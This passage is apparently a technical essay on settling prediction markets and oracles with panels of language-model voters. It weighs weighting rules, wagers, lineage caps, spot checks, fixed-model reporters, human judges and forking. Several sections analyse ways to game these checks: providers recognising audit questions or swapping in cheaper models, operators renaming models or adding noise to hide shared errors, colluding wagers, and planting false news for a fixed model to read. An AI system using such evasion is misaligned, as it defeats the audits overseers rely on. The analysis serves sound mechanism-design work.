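With four options, a voter who guesses gets a weight of zero, one who is right 70% of the time gets 1.95, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 3.30. The paper proves that no rule is more accurate on average if voters are independent given the right answer and the aggregator has shuffled the options. If all voters are equally accurate, the rule becomes a plain majority vote. Equal weights do no harm if the whole panel is one model, since no weights could favour one copy over another, but in a mixed panel they give every copy full weight.

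The rule needs to know how accurate each voter is. Without correct answers, an aggregator can look for the accuracies that best explain how often each pair of voters agrees. Alternatively, it can use verdicts from the second rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, as provisional truth. That rule picks the answer s with the highest value of

(votes for s) − (the sum of Eᵢ(s) over all voters i).

Eᵢ(s) is how often voter i would be expected to answer s if the other voters had answered differently:

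Eᵢ(s) is the average of P(i answers s | j answers a) over every other voter j and every answer a that j did not give.

The aggregator estimates these probabilities from past votes, so voters don't have to predict each other's votes as they do under the Surprisingly Popular rule. In the paper's example, two of four voters are always right and the other two vote by coin toss. If the vote splits evenly between the two pairs, a majority rule can only break the tie at random, but Inverse Surprising Popularity picks the answer of the pair that always agrees.

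Copies always agree too. Suppose two of the four voters are copies that are right 60% of the time, and the other two are right 80% of the time with independent errors. When the copies vote against the other two, the copies are wrong 91% of the time, yet the rule picks their answer. Optimal Weight does the same if it estimates accuracy from agreement, because it then puts the copies' accuracy at nearly 100% and the better voters' at about 57%.

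Optimal Weight's gains were small but consistent. With the strongest model from each of four families, it raised accuracy from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU, from 72.2% to 73.7% on picking which of two chatbot answers the dataset UltraFeedback rates higher, and from 85.2% to 85.8% on predicting who would leave a maternal health programme. On the MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, accuracy rose from 17% to only 25%. Optimal Weight also beat majority voting when the panel had two models from each family, although that breaks the independence assumption.

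Balasubramanian and colleagues object that these rules need many votes to estimate agreement accurately, and that differences in question difficulty can distort the estimates. Their own method also needs many votes.

### When reweighting can help

Other tests suggest that weighting votes helps little. On four tasks, Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method and weights based on known accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real majority vote and simulated independent voting. On the main sentence task, Dawid and Skene's method lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weights based on the measured correlations closed 21% of the gap on one task but did worse than a plain majority on another. Kohli did not test Ising models, and the two studies used different tasks, so it is unclear whether Ising models would have done better on Kohli's panel.

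Weighting can sometimes extract more independent votes than a panel's effective number of votes, because that number describes a panel whose members have equal weight. The panel with five copies and four better voters has an effective number of only 2.8, but an aggregator that recognised the copies would have five independent votes. Kohli's argument that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from a panel worth about two is therefore too strong as a general rule. This would not have worked for Kohli's own panel, because its correlations were spread widely and removing any one model changed the effective number by 0.13 at most.

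Weighting votes can't help when every voter is wrong, as all nine of Kohli's models were on about 5% of the sentence pairs. Overturning unanimous verdicts would do more harm than good, because most of them were right.

The same limit applies if most voters are wrong in ways that the aggregator can't predict. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the average of the judges' scores with their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This gives a few extreme scores little influence, but its guarantee holds only if fewer than half of the judges are corrupted. Acharya and colleagues point out that a corrupted majority can imitate any pattern of scores, so no one can identify the truth from the scores alone. This argument applies whether the corrupted judges are lying or mistaken.

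### Wagers as weights

Instead of estimating weights centrally, a mechanism can let each model choose its own. In WALLA, a design from *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026), each model submits a probability forecast and a wager w, which becomes its weight. Once the outcome is known, the model earns

w × (its score − the baseline − cw).

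The score comes from a proper scoring rule, and the baseline is the average score of the other models, weighted by their wagers. The constant c penalizes large wagers. If a model predicts that it will beat the baseline by A, its best wager is A / (2c), and if it predicts that it will do worse, its best wager is zero.

Luo and colleagues proved that a model earns the most on average by forecasting what it believes, regardless of what the others do or how much it wagers. The model's forecast affects its score but not the baseline. This gives the model a reason to be honest but doesn't guarantee that its forecast is accurate. The guarantee also requires someone to establish the outcome, so WALLA can weight forecasts but cannot settle a question of fact by itself.

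Wagers helped most when the models had different information. In one test, the panel was made up of copies of a medical model called Aloe, and only one copy was given the research abstract that each question was about. With eight copies, a plain average was right 67% of the time and WALLA was right 87% of the time, almost the same as the informed copy alone. When four different models answered MMLU questions without extra information, WALLA scored 86.8%, compared with 85.2% for a plain average and 87.2% for the best single model.

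The payout formula also partly discounts copies. Suppose several copies of a model share one forecast, a separate model has another, and each trusts its own. Every copy's baseline includes the other copies, so adding copies shrinks the advantage each one expects. In equilibrium, five copies together wager about twice as much as the separate model, and a hundred copies together wager about ten times as much, whereas equal votes would give those hundred copies a hundred times the weight.

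The guarantee holds for one model acting alone but not for several acting together. In a pool of two, one model could wager a tiny amount on an absurd forecast to lower the baseline for its partner. The first model would lose almost nothing, and the partner would collect a large payment from the designer.

An operator can also gain by splitting its wager between two identities. The cost of a wager rises with its square, so two identities that each wager half as much pay half the original cost between them. The formula implies that splitting an otherwise optimal wager benefits the operator whenever everyone else's wagers total more than 1.5 times its own, which would usually be true in a large pool.

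### Caps and quotas by lineage

A more direct remedy is to cap the total weight of each model lineage. If model X controls most of the stake, as in the example of six token holders, a cap would stop it from deciding every vote.

Even a perfectly enforced cap has limited benefits. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. By the formula for effective votes, a panel from one family would be worth at most 1.9 votes, however large it was, and a panel spread evenly over many families would be worth at most 2.9. The actual panel was worth about 2.6 votes and beat each of its judges working alone, which most of Kohli's panels did not. But in Kohli's test, the two models in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different developers, so a cap by developer would not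 have affected those pairs.

A cap also rewards operators for disguising their models. Suppose 70% of voters use one lineage and a cap limits it to 20% of the total weight. Each voter outside the lineage then has about nine times as much influence as each voter inside it, and an operator can gain that influence by giving its model another name. If the lineage's voters split evenly among four invented names, each group would have 17.5% of the votes and the cap would have no effect. Quotas that reserve seats for each lineage create an even stronger incentive to invent names, because every invented lineage gets its own seats.

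### Checking which model cast a vote

Enforcing a cap requires checking which model each voter runs. A similar problem is checking whether a company that sells access to a model supplies the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why this is difficult when the auditor sees only the model's output. A dishonest provider can recognise test questions and answer them with the advertised model, or mix answers from that model with answers from a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes tests harder to recognise by using ordinary questions and asking each only once.

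*API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising the returned text would be if the advertised model had written it, after adjusting for legitimate settings such as temperature. The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a provider replaced 10% of the answers, the method detected the replacement at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions.

These results are more encouraging for buyers than for oracles. At a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, a check of 1,000 honest validators would wrongly flag about 69. The test also needs many passages of text, whereas a vote may be a single yes or no. A validator could run the declared model for the audit and another for the vote. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) says that many stronger checks need access that hosted services don't give to outsiders.

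An aggregator could ignore names and look for voters whose errors coincide. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest testing whether the coupling between two voters is zero, which could expose disguised copies. But an operator can hide a coupling by adding noise. If two copies that are right 80% of the time each flip a random 10% of their votes, they agree only 82% of the time, and their accuracy falls to 74%. The operator could avoid losing accuracy on the questions it cares about by flipping votes only on the others.

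### Heavier penalties for shared errors

A designer can also increase the penalty for an error when more voters share it, as Ethereum does for the validators that maintain its ledger. A validator caught breaking certain rules loses more of its stake if many others are caught in the same period, and can lose all of it if those caught together hold a third of the total stake. Operators therefore have a reason to avoid widely used software.

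False names and split identities wouldn't help an oracle's voters avoid such a penalty, because their errors would still coincide. The penalty could also make a rare model the cheaper choice even if it were less accurate. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the share of voters who are wrong together, and the models' errors don't overlap. A model that is wrong 5% of the time and has 60% of the votes then costs each user, on average, more than seven times as much in penalties as one that is wrong 8% of the time and has 5% of the votes.

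But Ethereum can prove a violation from the validator's own signed messages, whereas a Schelling-point mechanism cannot prove that a vote was false. If it penalizes voters for disagreeing with the majority, a majority that shares an error pays nothing, and each dissenter's penalty grows with the number of dissenters.

Even a designer who later learns the truth could make honesty unprofitable. Suppose a wrong vote costs f, plus k times the share of voters who made the same mistake. A voter in a large panel believes with probability q that the answer is yes and expects everyone else to vote yes. Voting yes costs (1 − q)(f + k) on average, and voting no costs about qf. Honesty is cheaper only if

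k / f < (2q − 1) / (1 − q).

A voter who is 90% sure will vote honestly as long as k is less than eight times f. For a voter who is only 60% sure, the limit is half of f, and above it they do better by voting for the answer they think is false.

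## Tying the vote to something other than agreement

A mechanism that compares votes only with each other can't reward a voter for being right when the majority is wrong. It needs another source of truth to do that, at least occasionally. A designer can check a sample of the answers, let a fixed model answer first, call in human judges, or leave users to choose between rival versions of the system. Each option moves trust from the voters to someone or something else.

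### Spot checks

A spot check compares a report with an answer the designer has established by trusted means. The designer checks each report with probability q, and voters do not know in advance which ones will be checked. Unchecked reports earn either a payment for agreement or a flat rate.

The earlier example of a shared artefact shows how large q must be. In that example, models that are right 80% of the time earn 0.18 for honesty under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, but 0.45 for reporting the artefact. Gao and colleagues score checked reports by a similar rule, but compare them with trusted answers instead of a peer's. A checked report earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 on average if it is honest and 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 if it is based on the artefact.

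Suppose that honest work costs c more than reporting the artefact. With flat pay, honesty is more profitable if 0.30q > c. If unchecked reports earn the agreement payment, a panel that is honest earns more than one that reports the artefact only if

0.30q + 0.18(1 − q) − c > 0.45(1 − q), or q > (0.27 + c) / 0.57.

A voter who switches to honesty while everyone else reports the artefact earns nothing from agreement, so switching is worthwhile only if the check rate q exceeds (0.45 + c) / 0.75. The table gives the lowest sufficient check rate in each case.

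| Pay for unchecked reports | Honest work costs nothing extra | Honest work costs 0.03 extra |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | Anything above 0 | 10% |
| Agreement, all voters switch to honesty together | 47% | 53% |
| Agreement, one voter switches alone | 60% | 64% |

Flat pay needs fewer checks than agreement pay. Agreement pay rewards voters for reporting the artefact on every unchecked question, and the checks must outweigh that reward before honesty becomes the better choice. Flat pay also removes the advantage of voting as a block. A voter's earnings don't depend on the other reports, so a thousand copies of a model have the same reason to be honest as a single voter.

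Gao and colleagues proved a general version of this result. It applies if reporting the artefact is an equilibrium that pays everyone more than honesty when there are no checks or effort costs. Flat pay with spot checks then never needs a higher check rate than peer prediction, and it makes honesty the best choice whatever the others do. The condition held for every universal peer-prediction rule they knew of, provided all voters see the artefact identically. They also report that a peer-grading system with flat pay and spot checks worked well over three years in a large class.

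In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) disputed how far this result extends, because the necessary check rate depends on the size of the payments, which Gao's team held fixed. In the example, making the checked reward ten times larger cuts the rate from 10% to 1% with flat pay, and from 53% to about 9% with agreement pay. Their simulations favoured peer prediction. With 50 workers labelling 500 items, simple payments for agreement motivated effort more cheaply than checking 60% of the items. But simulated workers who made no effort answered at random, so they had no artefact to agree on. Xu and colleagues accept that shared signals that take little effort to find are common in practice and potentially a very strong objection to peer prediction. Copies of one model reading the same question are closer to that case than to the simulated workers.

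Spot checks also protect a voter who knows that the others share an honest mistake. If an unchecked report earns P for matching the majority and a checked one earns P for being right, this voter earns more by reporting the truth only if q exceeds one half. If unchecked reports earn flat pay instead, any q above zero is enough.

The trusted answers need not be perfect. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, showed how to score reports against a noisy check whose error rates are known. Suppose, in a simple yes-or-no version, that the check is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the voter. A voter who is right 80% of the time matches it 74% of the time, and (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 recovers the 80%. The correction fails if the check shares the voter's mistakes. If the voter is wrong on every question where the check is wrong, the match rate rises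 to 90% and the corrected score to 100%, the same as for a voter who is always right. Using a language model as the check therefore risks rewarding errors it shares with the voters.

The main drawback is that someone has to establish trusted answers, and everyone has to trust whoever does it. Checking 10% of the 354 disputes that UMA's voters settled in March 2026 would have meant about 35 investigations that month. The checks also have a limited effect on bribery. If a false report forfeits $10 when checked and the chance of a check, q, is 10%, a bribe has to exceed $1 per vote. That is more than the near-zero price of bribing a majority block when pay depends only on agreement, but it is very little compared with a market worth millions.

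### A fixed model that reports first

Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a July 2026 post by a company that builds infrastructure for decentralised AI, proposes taking the first answer from a language model whose weights and prompt the market's designer fixes before the market opens. Token holders can overturn that answer only by a supermajority. In UMA's oracle, by contrast, the person who proposes an answer can see the bets and may have placed some. Gensyn calls a reporter credibly neutral if its answer depends on the state of the world and never on who has bet what. The reporter must also be accurate, because a neutral reporter can still give wrong answers.

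Let ε be the model's error rate and α the share of votes needed to overturn its answer. An attacker who wants a false verdict faces one of two situations:

- With probability 1 − ε, the model is right, and the attacker needs a share α of the votes to overturn it.
- With probability ε, the model is wrong, and the attacker needs only slightly more than 1 − α to block the correction.

Gensyn measures the ease of each attack by multiplying its probability by the share of votes that the attacker does not need. This gives (1 − ε)(1 − α) for the first and εα for the second, and the larger of the two is the system's vulnerability. Raising α reduces the first figure and increases the second, so the vulnerability is lowest where they are equal. That happens at

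α = 1 − ε, where the vulnerability is ε(1 − ε).

A model that is wrong 5% of the time should therefore have a threshold of 95%, which gives a vulnerability of 4.75%. If attackers could influence the reporter, its error rate could take any value, and the designer's best choice would be a simple majority, with a vulnerability of 50%.

The probability of a false verdict depends on how many votes the attacker holds, so the 4.75% does not measure it. The next table uses the same assumptions to show how often the verdict is false when the model is wrong 5% of the time and all the other voters know the truth and vote for it.

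| Attacker's share of the votes | 50% threshold | 65% threshold | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 40% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 5% |

The 95% threshold protects very well against an attacker with most of the votes. But it does worse than a simple majority against an attacker with a quarter of them, the share that traders alleged in the minerals market, because that attacker can keep the model's mistakes from being overturned.

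### When other voters share the model's mistake

The proposal assumes that every voter except the attacker recognises a wrong report and votes to correct it. But voters who honestly share the model's mistake block the correction just as an attacker would. At a 95% threshold, voters with just over 5% of the stake can keep a wrong answer in place without any attacker. This follows from the voting rule, but Gensyn does not report it. The problem gets worse as the model improves, because an error rate of 1% would mean a 99% threshold, and just over 1% of the stake would then be enough.

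One large token holder who consults the same model as the reporter would be enough to block a correction, and using a different model may not help much. In Kota's tests on prediction-market questions, when one model was wrong, another was also wrong 63% to 77% of the time. Even a much weaker tendency to share mistakes would block most corrections. Suppose that 20 voters have equal stakes and each independently has a 10% chance of sharing the reporter's mistake. At least 19 of them must vote to overturn it, which happens only 39% of the time. If a simple majority were enough, they would almost always overturn it.

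Abstentions could make this worse. UMA sets its threshold as a share of all staked tokens, and its average turnout is 92%. If a 95% threshold worked the same way, even a unanimous vote at that turnout would be too small to overturn anything.

If corrections always fail, a system is only as accurate as its first reporter. That may be acceptable if the model is very good and attackers could otherwise buy a majority. But the voters then add little beyond protection against errors that nearly all of them object to, so users are in effect trusting one model. A designer who expects a fifth of honest voters to share the model's mistakes should set the threshold no higher than 80%, and lower to allow for attackers.

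The right threshold also depends on the questions. Kota cites a Chainlink Labs study in which a GPT-4o oracle was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84.3% of political ones, and the formula would set the thresholds at those values. Disputed questions are probably harder than average. Wen and colleagues tested five models on disputed Polymarket questions, and each disagreed with the final outcome on between 10% and 29% of them. If the models were wrong every time they disagreed, the thresholds would range from 90% down to 71%, and the vulnerability from 9% up to 20%.

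Gensyn suggests setting the threshold separately for each question, using the model's own estimate of its error rate. This works only if the estimates are accurate, meaning that the model is wrong on 20% of the questions where it estimates a 20% chance of error. Gensyn also considers questions with several possible answers. If a model's 5% of errors are spread evenly over four wrong answers, an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer gets it from the model only 1.25% of the time, and the vulnerability falls to about 1.2%. Language models tend to repeat the same mistakes, as Gensyn acknowledges, so this advantage may be small. Gensyn recommends auditing a model on questions that have already been settled and paying people to find its biases.

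A fixed model is also predictable, so anyone with access to its weights can look for questions it will get wrong and then bet on them. Gensyn's own platform, Delphi, lets the creator of a market choose the model in advance, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*. A creator who intended to bet could choose a model with a weakness they knew how to exploit. Even if the model's answer doesn't depend on the bets, a trader can change that answer by planting a false news report for the model to read, and this doesn't violate the formal definition of neutrality.

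Users must at least be able to confirm that the promised model ran. The investment firm a16z had proposed locking a model and prompt into each contract, and Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objected that the decisions have to be reproducible. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a way to verify a model's decision cryptographically. This would show which model ran, which is hard to establish for a panel of separate voters, but it would not show that the model's answer was true.

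### Human judges

A mechanism can instead send doubtful questions to people. Kota proposes letting three models settle a question only if they agree and their average confidence is high. The table shows how accurate the whole system would have been on the 1,189 test questions if people had answered the rest without error. The totals follow from Kota's counts.

| Questions that go to people | Number | Accuracy of the whole system |
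|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.9% |
| Split votes | 211 | 90.4% |
| Split votes and unanimous votes with low confidence | 626 | 99.0% |

Disagreement alone is a poor trigger for human review because it misses 114 unanimous errors. Adding the confidence test catches all but 12 of them, but people then have to settle more than half of the questions. Results might be worse on new questions, since Kota chose the confidence cut-off using the same questions it was tested on. Answers were judged right or wrong by whether they matched the rulings of Kalshi's own staff.

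Random checks can find some errors that have no warning sign. If people had checked a random 5% of the unanimous verdicts (about 49 questions), they would have found about six errors. That would have shown the designer that unanimous panels were wrong more than one time in ten.

Human judgement is slow and costs far more than a model's answer. Kalshi's staff check outcomes against sources named in advance and refer ambiguous cases to a review committee. Kota notes that this approach gives clear accountability but does not easily scale to thousands of simultaneous markets. Users also have to trust one company, though a regulated one. Human judges who repeat a chatbot's answer would bring back the correlated error they are paid to remove, so judges need time, access to other evidence and a duty to explain their decisions.

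Courts can order people to produce documents and testify under oath, which no voting mechanism can do. But a lawsuit can take years and cost more than most markets are worth, and a court needs identifiable parties within its reach. A blockchain contract may also have paid out irreversibly before the court rules. Courts are therefore better suited to deterring fraud or settling a few very large disputes than to serving as a routine oracle.

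Vitalik Buterin was still dissatisfied with both approaches in January 2026. According to DL News, he argued that token-based voting lets large holders push through their preferred answers, and that a system in which people control the data is no longer truly decentralised. His 2015 proposal leaves the final decision to the system's users.

### Letting users choose between rival versions

In its purest form, Buterin's scheme splits the system into two copies whenever voters disagree, one for each answer. Users then ask their future questions in whichever copy they trust. Few users would want to make that choice for every question, so he proposed a vote with a fallback. The majority's answer stands unless someone raises an alarm within an hour by depositing 50 times the normal reward, P. The system splits only if someone does. In the copy that users keep, voters who chose its answer earn 5P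 and the others lose 10P. The person who raised the alarm either gains 50P or loses the deposit.

If users always keep the copy with the true answer, a voter faces these payoffs when nobody else raises the alarm:

| | Vote for the true answer | Vote for the false answer | Vote against the majority and raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the true answer | P | 0 | −60P |
| Most others vote for the false answer | 0 | P | 55P |

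If the majority lies, every voter has a strong reason to expose the lie, so voters should expect the truth to win and vote for it. A block of copies with 90% of the votes can decide any question under a simple majority rule, but here a single outsider can challenge the block and cost each copy 10P.

The outsider's confidence in the users matters as much as the evidence. Suppose the outsider is certain the majority is wrong and believes users will keep the true copy with probability u. Raising the alarm earns 55P if they do and loses 60P if they don't, while joining the majority earns P, so raising the alarm is better only if u is above 53%. If users ask the same language model which copy to follow, they may keep the false one, and the only voter who was right would lose 60P.

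Some users, such as other blockchain contracts and household devices, can only follow fixed rules and cannot judge the copies for themselves. Buterin suggested that they follow the copy whose currency has the higher market price, since people will pay more for the one they trust. To mislead them, an attacker would have to outbid everyone else and would end up holding a nearly worthless currency. But the price is a less independent check if the traders' judgments are correlated. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns of feedback loops if AI systems write the news, trade on it and settle the markets.

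Splitting also has practical drawbacks. Every mechanism needs its own currency and can't control valuable assets that belong to another system. A contract can copy its own tokens into both versions, but not the dollars in a bank account that back someone else's token, so a market that pays in such a token still needs one final answer.

The prediction market Augur uses a version of this fallback. According to The Defiant, Augur splits into two "universes" once a dispute reaches 2.5% of its token, REP, and holders must move their tokens to the universe they consider truthful. The process is slow. Augur's *Phase 1* describes an eight-week contest in which REP holders stake money against an attacker until one side runs out or the split takes over. The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* describes a newer design that creates and auctions more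 tokens after a split, so an attacker would have to buy control twice. That makes a deliberate attack more expensive, but it doesn't stop token holders from sincerely choosing the wrong universe.

### Questions that something outside can check

How much these remedies can achieve depends on the question. A computer can check a formal proof, run a program's tests or read a blockchain's own records. *SoK* gives the example of a market on how much money a blockchain service will hold at the end of the year. The contract can look up the figure itself, so it needs no voters.

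Official records and later events can check many other answers. If a model wrongly concludes that a bill has not become law, the published statute can reveal the error. A designer can pay part of each voter's reward at once and hold back the rest until the record appears, so that ordinary questions also serve as cheap spot checks. Delaying the verdict is a bigger problem than delaying part of the reward, because traders want their money before the record is complete.

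A spot check is only as reliable as the record it uses. Gensyn describes a market on the temperature in Paris that depended on a single airport sensor. In April 2026 the sensor's readings differed from those of every other weather source in the city, and a trader made more than $21,000. The authorities then began investigating possible tampering. Every voter could have reported the sensor's reading honestly, and a spot check against the same sensor would have confirmed their answer.

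Some questions, such as what two leaders said in a private call, have true answers that outsiders cannot see. Checks on other questions can still encourage honest work on these, but only if voters can't tell which questions the designer can check. If they can, a 10% check rate overall might mean 20% on the checkable half and none on the rest, where voters could again report an artefact without penalty. Xu and colleagues describe a rule by Kong and Schoenebeck that needs no outside answer. It pays voters who make more effort for correctly predicting what those who make less effort will say, assuming that a careful voter also sees what a careless one sees. But without any outside check, nobody can measure how often the whole panel is wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that more samples from the same models cannot solve this problem, and that progress requires outside evidence or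 a way to break the correlation between errors.

### Questions with no outside answer

Other questions have no hidden fact to find. Gensyn's examples include whether Zelenskyy's outfit was a suit, whether a comment was objective, and whether a business decision was negligent. More evidence or a better model won't settle these questions if people disagree about what the words mean. Spot checks can still measure how closely voters follow a particular judge, but a different judge might give the opposite answer.

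The simplest remedy is to rewrite the question before anyone bets on it. A contract could define a suit as a matching jacket and trousers, or depend on whether a named newspaper will call the outfit a suit. Either version is easier to check but changes the original question slightly. Where no definition is precise enough, the contract can name a judge or committee whose decision is final. The parties then have to trust the judge or committee to be fair, but they know who will decide before they bet.

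A contract can also return the stakes without settling on an answer. UMA's AI proposer can already report "Too Early" when the evidence is insufficient, and a similar option could cover questions whose wording has no agreed meaning. However, refunds give a trader who is about to lose an incentive to make a clear question look ambiguous.

Splitting the system is still an option, and it lets people with different standards go separate ways without deciding who is right. Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum are also still useful for collecting honest opinions, but the result is a poll, and its value depends on whose opinions it represents. A thousand copies of one model would contribute only one reading of the word "suit", even if every copy reported honestly.
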